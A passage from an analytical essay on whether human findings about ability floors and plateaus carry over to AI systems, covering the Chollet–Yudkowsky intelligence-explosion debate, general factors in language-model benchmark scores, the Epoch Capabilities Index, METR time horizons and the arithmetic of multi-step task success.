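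Terviö describes the cause as "a mystery". The Swedish plateau seems to be real in that sample, but it does not appear in much larger samples from two similar countries, so it is a weak basis for a general claim about ability. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) have published the files needed to repeat their analysis (*tervio/steeper-at-the-top*), so a researcher with access to the Swedish registers could apply the same rules to all three countries.

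### A study that could separate the models

A decisive study would group people by ability and compare what they go on to achieve. It should follow everyone who starts a demanding course or career, including those who leave. Its ability test needs questions hard enough to separate the most able people, as the study of precocious youth did by giving 12-year-olds a college entrance exam. Testing people twice would show how much of each score is error. The measure of achievement should have no maximum that people can reach, so the number and importance of someone's discoveries would be better than a grade. Researchers should also measure persistence and other strengths, in case people of lower ability got in because they had more of them.

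Researchers need many people at the low end of the scale to test for a floor, and many at the high end to tell a plateau from a continuing rise. If 300 people below a proposed floor all make a serious attempt and none succeeds, we can be 95% confident that their success rate is below 1%. A plateau is harder to establish, because researchers have to show that the slope is nearly zero, not just fail to detect one. Estimating the slope above an IQ of 130 to within 0.1 standard deviations of the outcome per standard deviation of ability would take about 3,000 people in that range. A random sample would need about 135,000 people to include that many, but the 476,000 Finnish men with test scores should include more than 10,000. Researchers should state how small a slope would count as a plateau before they look at the data.

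Even such a study would not show that raising someone's ability would improve the outcome, because more able people may also have had richer parents or better schools. Comparing brothers, as Bastani and colleagues did for income, removes much of the influence of family background. Brothers can still differ in health and motivation, so researchers would need to measure those too.

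## Whether the findings about people apply to AI systems

All of this evidence compares people with other people. Using it to judge AI systems requires two assumptions that researchers dispute. The first is that we can learn something about abilities beyond the human range from results within it. The second is that AI systems have something like the general ability that IQ tests estimate.

### The argument from human genius

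In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the engineer who created the neural network tool Keras, used evidence about exceptional people to predict what machines could do. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design successively better ones until machines far surpass people. Chollet thought this impossible, partly because people with extremely high IQs do not achieve proportionally more. He cited reported IQs of 126 for the physicist Richard Feynman and 124 for the biologist James Watson, and concluded that people's circumstances limit them more than their raw intelligence does.

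The plateau model can be extended to machines. If the best human minds already get nearly all the benefit that ability can offer, a more able machine would do only slightly better than they do.

The two scores are weak evidence even about people, as are the laureates Terman missed, and for the same reason. IQs in the 120s are so much more common than IQs above 150 that many great scientists would score in the 120s even if ability mattered enormously. "In proportion" is also hard to interpret, since an IQ only ranks people. And among the precocious children described earlier, the rates of doctorates and patents kept rising well above an IQ of 126.

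Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took a different line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that human achievement sets no bound on what greater ability can do, because human brains vary so little. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. Nor could it have contained complicated machinery that other brains lack. Suppose that some new mental faculty needs ten genes, each of which half the population carries. The chance that one person has all ten is

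(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000

which is too rare for natural selection to favour the separate genes. Nearly everyone must therefore share the same complex faculties, and geniuses differ from other people only in small variations on one design.

Yudkowsky then made two comparisons outside the human range. The cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but this does not show that people can't. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself without studying any human games, surpassed all human players after three days. No person could have rediscovered centuries of Go strategy alone and then beaten the champions.

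He also made a point about evidence, which Bayes' rule expresses exactly. Let *E* be the record of what human geniuses have achieved:

odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E if vast ability pays off) / P(E if it does not)

Yudkowsky found it easy to imagine a world in which a mind with 100 times the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking a million times faster, could do a great deal. In that world, von Neumann himself would have been no more impressive than he was in ours. If so, von Neumann's record is nearly as likely whether or not such a mind could do a great deal, and it barely changes the odds.

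This argument is convincing for machines far beyond any human mind. It is less convincing for a system only slightly better than the best specialists at some task, because the slope among those specialists is right next to the range in question. Developers often compare their systems with human experts, so human studies could still be relevant to the next gain in a system's score, even if we can learn little from them about the distant future.

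### Where greater ability pays off

Removing the bound does not show that more ability helps in any particular field. One of Yudkowsky's own examples makes this clear. To explain how one method of prediction can be more general than another, he used Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is

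(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule knows nothing about the coin at first, but it learns the bias within a few hundred tosses. It cannot detect patterns in the order of the results, which people can. In the long run, the share of correct guesses is:

| Sequence | Always guessing heads | Laplace's rule | A person who spots patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 73% | 73% | 73% |
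| Heads, tails, tails, repeating | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Nobody, however clever, can guess the biased coin correctly more than 73% of the time, so performance reaches a true plateau at a level set by the coin. With the repeating sequence, each more general method does better until someone finds the pattern. Whether extra ability helps therefore depends on how much is left to discover.

AlphaGo Zero discovered a great deal about Go that human players had missed, which shows that human limits are not necessarily the limits of ability. But Go is unusually well suited to AI because the rules are fixed, the result is unambiguous, and a program can quickly play millions of games against itself. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore poor evidence about work that depends on slow physical experiments.

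People inherit knowledge as well as brains, which also complicates the comparison with chimpanzees. Chollet noted that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a small vocabulary and no writing. Like chimpanzees, people of that time built no rockets, though their brains were much like ours. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, likewise credits the advances of the past 50,000 years to accumulated tools such as writing and mathematics, with little change in the brain. These facts are consistent with a floor on the ability needed to build up such a culture. Chimpanzees fall below it and people are above it, but what people achieve depends heavily on what earlier generations left them. An AI system trained on much of the world's writing starts with a large part of that inheritance.

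Yudkowsky did not deny that bottlenecks exist. He imagined AI researchers whose minds ran 1,000 times faster but who could do no new experiments in physics or biology, only work on computers. He guessed that progress might then speed up by a factor of 50. That guess is compatible with two quite different shapes. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the work speeds up by a factor *k*, while the rest takes as long as before. The overall gain is

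S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If k = 1,000 gives S = 50, then *f* is about 98%, and the remaining 2% limits the gain to a factor of about 53, however fast the researchers think. A gain of 50 is therefore already close to the maximum. Alternatively, progress may grow as a power of speed, S = k^0.57, in which case another thousandfold increase in speed would multiply progress by another 50.

Yudkowsky expected intelligent agents to find ways round most bottlenecks, which favours the second shape. He cited the continued growth of the world economy as evidence. But the economy has also gained people, machines and farmland, so its growth alone cannot be used to measure how much ability contributed. His disagreement with Chollet has to be settled separately for each field.

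### The general factor in language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, differ in how well they do on benchmarks, just as people differ on mental tests. Researchers can therefore look for a general factor in the same way, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, convert each column to standard deviations from its average, and calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Then they find the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, called the first principal component. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, its share of the variation is

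(1 + (K − 1)·r) / K

With ten benchmarks, the share is 10% if r = 0, 55% if r = 0.5 and 82% if r = 0.8. Factor analysis proper excludes the part of each score that is unique to one test, which usually lowers the share, so percentages from different methods are only roughly comparable.

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found several abilities. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word, together accounted for 82% of the variation. These factors were themselves correlated, at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could be a more general factor above them. The statistical model also fitted the data poorly, as expected with barely more language models than tasks.

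A single factor stood out in a study with a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They report that in people the average correlation is 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variation.

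Part of this difference comes from the tests. Random error weakens correlations, and benchmarks with hundreds of questions contain little of it. Ilić and Gignac put the typical reliability of their tests at 0.97, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 for the parts of a human IQ test. Dividing each average correlation by the reliability removes the effect of the error:

models: 0.73 / 0.97 ≈ 0.75

people: 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 0.61

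This closes almost half the gap. The tests were also more alike than those in a good IQ test. They included no spatial tasks, and some of the knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99.

More recent models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. All ten benchmarks depended strongly on it. A model's result on one of these benchmarks is therefore a good guide to its results on the others. The analysis does not show what the factor reflects, though two obvious candidates are the models' size and age.

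### Size and release date

If developers make every new model bigger and train it for longer, and this raises all its scores, then a sample that runs from old, small models to new, large ones will show strong correlations between any two benchmarks. This will happen even if scores on the two benchmarks are unrelated among models of the same generation. The unusually wide range of ability strengthens the correlations, which is the reverse of range restriction, where a narrow range weakens them.

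Krakauer checked for this by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time. He had collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks. Release date alone accounted for 47–72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. The first principal component explained 90% of the variation before the correction and 77% after it. Models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others.

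In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. He used scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. In a standard analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. His own statistical model, which takes size into account, produced two large factors that accounted for 41% and 36%.

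His results support a weaker conclusion than this. Besides adding size, the model converts each percentage score *p* to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. When Kearns made that conversion but left size out, he got almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the change of scale had divided the factor. Controlling for size directly lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained. The lower figure happens to be within the usual range for people.

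Ilić and Gignac also found that size explains only part of the factor. General ability correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. But size is an incomplete measure of the resources behind a model. A small model trained on more or better text can outperform a larger one, so some of the factor that remains after these corrections may still reflect how much a developer spent.

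Krakauer also argues that the general factor has begun to break up as developers specialize. Its share of the variance in scores fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those from the following six months. But each group had only seven models, and specialization is not the only possible explanation. With five benchmarks, shares of 92% and 77% correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. If general ability and the specific parts of each score are independent, the correlation would fall this far if the later models differed about half as much in general ability. Average scores had also risen from 59% to 80%, which left less room for the best models' scores to differ. Krakauer reports a share of 64% for a still later group, but that group had only four models, and his own statistical checks did not confirm a second factor.

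He also found that, once he had removed the general factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the method produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the general factor, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If *K* quantities with equal variance always add up to zero, their average correlation is

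−1 / (K − 1)

which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off. More informative is which pairs stayed positive: advanced mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor accounts for most of the variation, a single number can summarize a model fairly well. The research organization Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

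score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b·(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models need not all have taken the same tests, because an old benchmark and a new one end up on the same scale if some models have taken both or a chain of other benchmarks links them.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* give the index values below for four leading models. The last two columns apply the formula to two invented benchmarks with difficulties of 125 and 160, both with a steepness of 0.1.

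| Model | Release | Index | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 52% | 3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 85% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 92% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 99% | 67% |

Progress seems to have nearly stopped after GPT-5 on the easier benchmark, but most of the gain on the harder one came after GPT-5. The apparent plateau occurs because the easier test is saturated, and the index avoids this problem by giving more weight to tests that still separate the models. According to another Epoch page from September 2026, the index's highest value has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

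The index's units need the same care as IQ points. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so a model at 167 does not have 11% more ability than one at 150. With a steepness of 0.1, a ten-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, whatever the starting point. The index places a model relative to the difficulty of tasks, whereas an IQ places a person relative to other people, so the index is more suitable as the horizontal axis of a graph of, say, uplift against ability. But the tasks are benchmark questions, and the formula does not connect them with harm.

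### How the factor differs from *g* in people

The first problem is sampling. Studies of *g* can draw people from a population that exists independently of the study, such as all the young men in a country, but models have no such population, so "the top 1%" means almost nothing for them. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, and that the field changes quickly. Many public models are also slightly altered copies of others, which is why Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their original list. A researcher who keeps more copies, or adds more obsolete models, will get a different general factor.

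Developers can also train models for the tests themselves. Krakauer notes that companies optimize their models for well-known benchmarks, and Kearns describes how test questions sometimes end up in the training data. Studies have found large shifts in scores after rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem. If the best-funded developers prepare most thoroughly for all the popular benchmarks, scores on these will rise together, and part of the general factor will measure preparation. People can practise for an IQ test too, but seldom with the actual questions, and most don't prepare extensively.

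A developer's training choices can raise one ability and lower another, even when the two would otherwise rise together. Burnell and colleagues compared models with and without instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. Tuned models tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting the next word (−0.50). The models also differed in other ways, so the tuning may not have caused all of this.

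The most important difference for safety testing is that models have uneven abilities by human standards. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people:

- Raven's matrices are missing-piece puzzles like those in the Norwegian armed forces' test.
- In a spatial memory test, players search for tokens in a set of boxes and should avoid reopening boxes they have already ruled out.
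- In the Wisconsin card test, they have to infer a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes.

The best models matched or beat a small group of people when the tests were in text, but most did much worse with pictures. People found the matrices harder in text, getting 43% right, compared with 81% for pictures in an earlier study. In the memory test, people mostly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened. The models had a complete record of their moves, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Adding a written description of the same boxes raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easier picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs.

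Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tests were hard for each model and each person. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely as people matched one another. The other eight models showed no match or did relatively better where people did worse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the most capable models in the study, so the gaps between models and people may narrow as models improve. The study predates the current generation of models, and its human comparison rests on only 11 people.

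The results showed a general factor alongside these gaps. Across the ten models, the combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks. But the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09, even though matrices of this kind are among the most respected single measures of reasoning in people. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the link may not be weak. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using one familiar test to estimate a model's general ability.

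Floors and plateaus work differently when a model's abilities are uneven. A person who can plan a difficult experiment can almost certainly also read a photograph of the equipment, so an employer can learn a good deal about both skills from one test score. A model might plan better than any human expert and still misread the photograph. If the work needs both skills, the model could be above a plateau in planning and below a floor in vision, and a higher planning score would not mean better work until its vision improved. An improvement in vision could then suddenly make the model able to use its planning ability in the work, with little change in its average score.

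For the same reason, the levels found in people do not apply to AI systems. Even if a physics degree required an SAT mathematics score of 600, a model that scores 600 would not have the same prospects as a student with that score. The student's prospects also depend on abilities that usually accompany such a score in people, such as remembering last week's lecture and noticing a mistake in the laboratory. The lessons about measurement still apply, because ceilings, selected samples and arbitrary scales distort a graph in the same way whether its points represent people or machines.

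AI models allow experiments that are impossible with people. Nobody can raise a random half of a school class by 15 IQ points and see who becomes a scientist, but a developer can train the same design at several sizes. Google did this with PaLM 2, at four sizes from 3.9 to 16.1 billion parameters. Ilić and Gignac report that performance rose with size, though not in a straight line on every test. Researchers could set each version the same realistic task hundreds of times and directly measure how performance changes with ability, without differences in family wealth confounding the result.

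## How gradual gains in ability change success on long tasks

If a developer gave the same task to successively larger versions of a model, the way scores changed with model size would depend on the task's length and the scoring method. The same steady gains in ability can produce scores that stay near the minimum on one test and level off on another.

### The logistic success curve

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, described above, is a logistic curve. It is simpler when we write it in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a system with ability *C* and a task of difficulty *D*,

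odds = e^(α·(C − D))

Each extra index point multiplies the odds by the same amount, but its effect on the success rate varies a lot. With a steepness α of 0.1 per index point, the gains are:

| Rise in success rate | Index points needed | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 24 | 9 |
| 10% to 50% | 22 | 40 |
| 50% to 90% | 22 | 40 |
| 90% to 99% | 24 | 9 |

At the recent pace of about 14 index points a year, the best systems would take a little over a year and a half to get through each row. The logistic curve rises at every level of ability, so it has no floor or plateau. But someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the systems were below a floor, and someone who saw only the last row that they had reached a plateau.

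### The arithmetic of many steps

Long tasks make the apparent floor sharper. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. If mistakes are independent, then

P(success) = pⁿ

To find the length that the system completes with probability *s*, we set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

n = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, this is ln 0.5 / ln p.

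| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

On a test of single steps, a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.99% looks like a plateau because the gain is less than one percentage point. On a task of 1,000 steps, the same rise takes the system from almost certain failure to 90% success. Hsu and Schombert used this kind of compounding to explain why so few students with low SAT scores earned high grades across many physics courses.

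When mistakes are rare, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the task length completed half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. Going from 8 steps to 16 requires accuracy to rise from 91.7% to 95.8%, but going from 64 to 128 requires only a rise from 98.9% to 99.5%.

### An experiment with a running sum

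Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long language models can carry out a simple procedure. To isolate this ability, they supplied the necessary plan and knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they gave it a word, and it had to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

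The first experiment used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and required them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Since the models already had the necessary knowledge and arithmetic, the larger models' advantage must have come from greater reliability.

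Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, while falling to 50% in 15 turns implies an average of only about 95.5% per turn. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the task went on, and tested two explanations by editing the record of earlier turns. When they replaced every earlier answer with a correct one, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the record caused some of the decline. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the share of wrong answers, which showed that the models were more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own mistakes.

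Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed well when the record was long and correct, but mistakes in the record still made them less accurate. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they worked out each turn afresh without referring back to their earlier answers.

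In a second experiment, the researchers gave each model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the error rate per step that would produce each result if errors were independent and equally likely at every step.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 steps | 1 in 1,940 |
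| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

If GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet each did 1,000 single additions at these error rates, both would most likely get every one right, but they differ by a factor of five on the long task. These models are from 2025, so the results are more useful for showing how large a difference short tasks can hide than for judging what current systems can do.

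The task is also artificial. A program could add up the list instantly, and a model can split the list into parts. Sinha and colleagues regard improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### When errors are not constant

The formula pⁿ gives the wrong answer whenever the error rate changes during a task. If errors make further errors more likely, as in the first experiment, long tasks are harder than the formula predicts.

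Correcting mistakes has the opposite effect. Suppose a system notices and repairs a fraction *c* of its errors before they do harm. Its effective error rate is then (1 − c) times the original, and the length of task it completes half the time grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c). With 99% accuracy per step, a system that repairs nine errors in ten can complete tasks of about 690 steps half the time, instead of 69. Adapting to mistakes seems to matter in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the best-known measure of task length, lists it along with greater reliability as a main reason AI systems can now complete longer tasks.

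Steps also differ in difficulty. If one step in a 100-step task has a 20% chance of success and the system cannot retry it, overall success can't exceed 20%, even if the other 99 steps are perfect. If those easier steps are already nearly perfect, halving their error rate would add almost nothing. Factors other than ability, such as missing equipment, could also limit success.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

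In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extending the trend among the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 got almost no problems right on a simple arithmetic test until they reached about 13 billion parameters. Scores then rose sharply, as if models needed a minimum size to do arithmetic.

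Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic answer usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If an answer has five digits, raising the accuracy on each digit from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the models improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

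Wei and colleagues had already noticed that small models' predictions were improving before their test scores did, so the disagreement was mostly about whether to call the jump a property of the model or of the test. For a task where a nearly correct answer is useless, the all-or-nothing score is what matters, even if partial credit gives better warning of a coming jump.

Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every jump, so some may be real. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain value, even when scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues found the same year that extra training on a task made the jump appear in less capable models. They used this to predict when models without the extra training would improve, for models trained with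 up to four times as much computing power.

The choice of scoring still affects whether current systems appear to improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recently asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers. The staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so a count of useful designs would show no progress. A graded rating does show progress. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was "clearly below" it.

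### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it would have a 50% chance of success. A system usually works several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score most of them automatically. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It now runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve uses the logarithm of human time. With *t* for the human time, *h* for the 50% horizon and β for the steepness, it is

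P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is the logistic curve from the start of the section, with ln h as the system's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty.

METR (2026) published the first five estimates below in January. The last is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
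|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports second-hand that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

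Horizons at 80% reliability are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam gives about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. His comparisons also imply roughly six to nine hours for the newest systems, but that is an extrapolation from capability indexes.

The gap between the two horizons is informative. If errors were constant, the 50% horizon would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio is at least four. A ratio of exactly four corresponds to β = 1, and the two models then predict these success rates for a system with a 16-hour horizon:

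| Human time for the task | METR's curve with β = 1 | Constant errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 6% |

METR's curve falls more slowly because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, and found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, GPT-5 would succeed six times out of six on only about 2% of tasks. Its failures therefore came largely from particular tasks it could not do, rather than from bad luck spread evenly over all of them.

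### What the horizon leaves uncertain

The time horizons of the best systems are based on few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. According to Faisal, most human times in the November set are also estimates.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's data to see how much these uncertainties matter. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Estimates of how fast horizons grow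 are therefore more reliable than estimates of their length, unless the people who attempted the hardest tasks were unusually skilled, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the period and the tasks. In January METR estimated it at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the older set of tasks, the estimate for the period since 2024 was 109 days.

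METR does not report a horizon at 99% reliability, because that would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. With β = 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon at 50% reliability would have a horizon of about 10 minutes at 99%. This drop matters for any plan that allows only one attempt.

Real work is also less tidy than METR's tasks. The people METR timed were new to the projects, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates on tasks that the company's own researchers handed to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code:

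| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit the kind of curve METR uses to each pair of figures, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, still far below a working week. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are rough, especially at 80%, because they extend a curve based on two points to much shorter tasks. The researchers may also have handed over different kinds of work in October. But Naam also estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at nine minutes. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly since June than METR's trend would predict.

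If this is right, agents are succeeding more often on long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Someone who can try many times and check the results would benefit much more from this than someone who needs the first attempt to work.

### A straight line and an exponential

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the Epoch index rose by about 24 points, while the time horizon grew about 61-fold. Since then, the index has kept rising by roughly the same number of points each year, and the horizon has kept doubling.

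The multi-step formula explains how both can be true. Suppose that the odds of getting one step right follow the logistic curve. When errors are rare, the error rate is close to e^(−α·(C − D)), and the number of steps completed half the time is

n ≈ 0.69 / (error rate) ≈ 0.69 · e^(α·(C − D))

If ability *C* rises linearly over time, the length of tasks a model can complete grows exponentially, doubling with every ln 2 / α points. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five index points. At 14 points a year, it would double every 4.3 months, which is close to the pace METR found. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon doubled with about every four points on average.

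METR's graph would also be a straight line if METR plotted the logarithm of its horizon, so the graphs' different shapes do not show that one understates progress or the other exaggerates it. The steady ratio of index points to doublings of the horizon is more informative, because researchers can use it to estimate one from the other.

That exchange rate may not hold at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI systems rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. About half of the doublings in horizon between GPT-4 and GPT-5 took place in that 2-to-30-minute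 range.

The index may not stay on a straight line either. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation at Anthropic that found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate includes unreleased Anthropic models, so an index of public models could miss some of the acceleration.

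How suddenly a particular long task becomes possible depends on why systems fail at it. With a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, success would rise as follows:

| Rise in success rate | Constant errors | METR's curve with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 10% | 6 months | 24 months |
| 10% to 90% | 16 months | 23 months |

If failures come from many small, independent slips, AI systems can go from almost never completing a task to occasionally completing it within half a year. METR's curve implies a much longer warning, but it averages over many different tasks, and the success rate on any one of them may rise faster. If a dangerous task has a single very hard step, the success rate might not improve for years and then rise quickly once systems can do that step.

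## What limits success in biology, cyber operations and persuasion

The multi-step formula pⁿ implies that a system that never makes a mistake always succeeds. Real projects also depend on things that skill at the work cannot supply, such as money, equipment, time or luck. A simple way to allow for them is to multiply by a factor *q*, the chance that everything else is in place:

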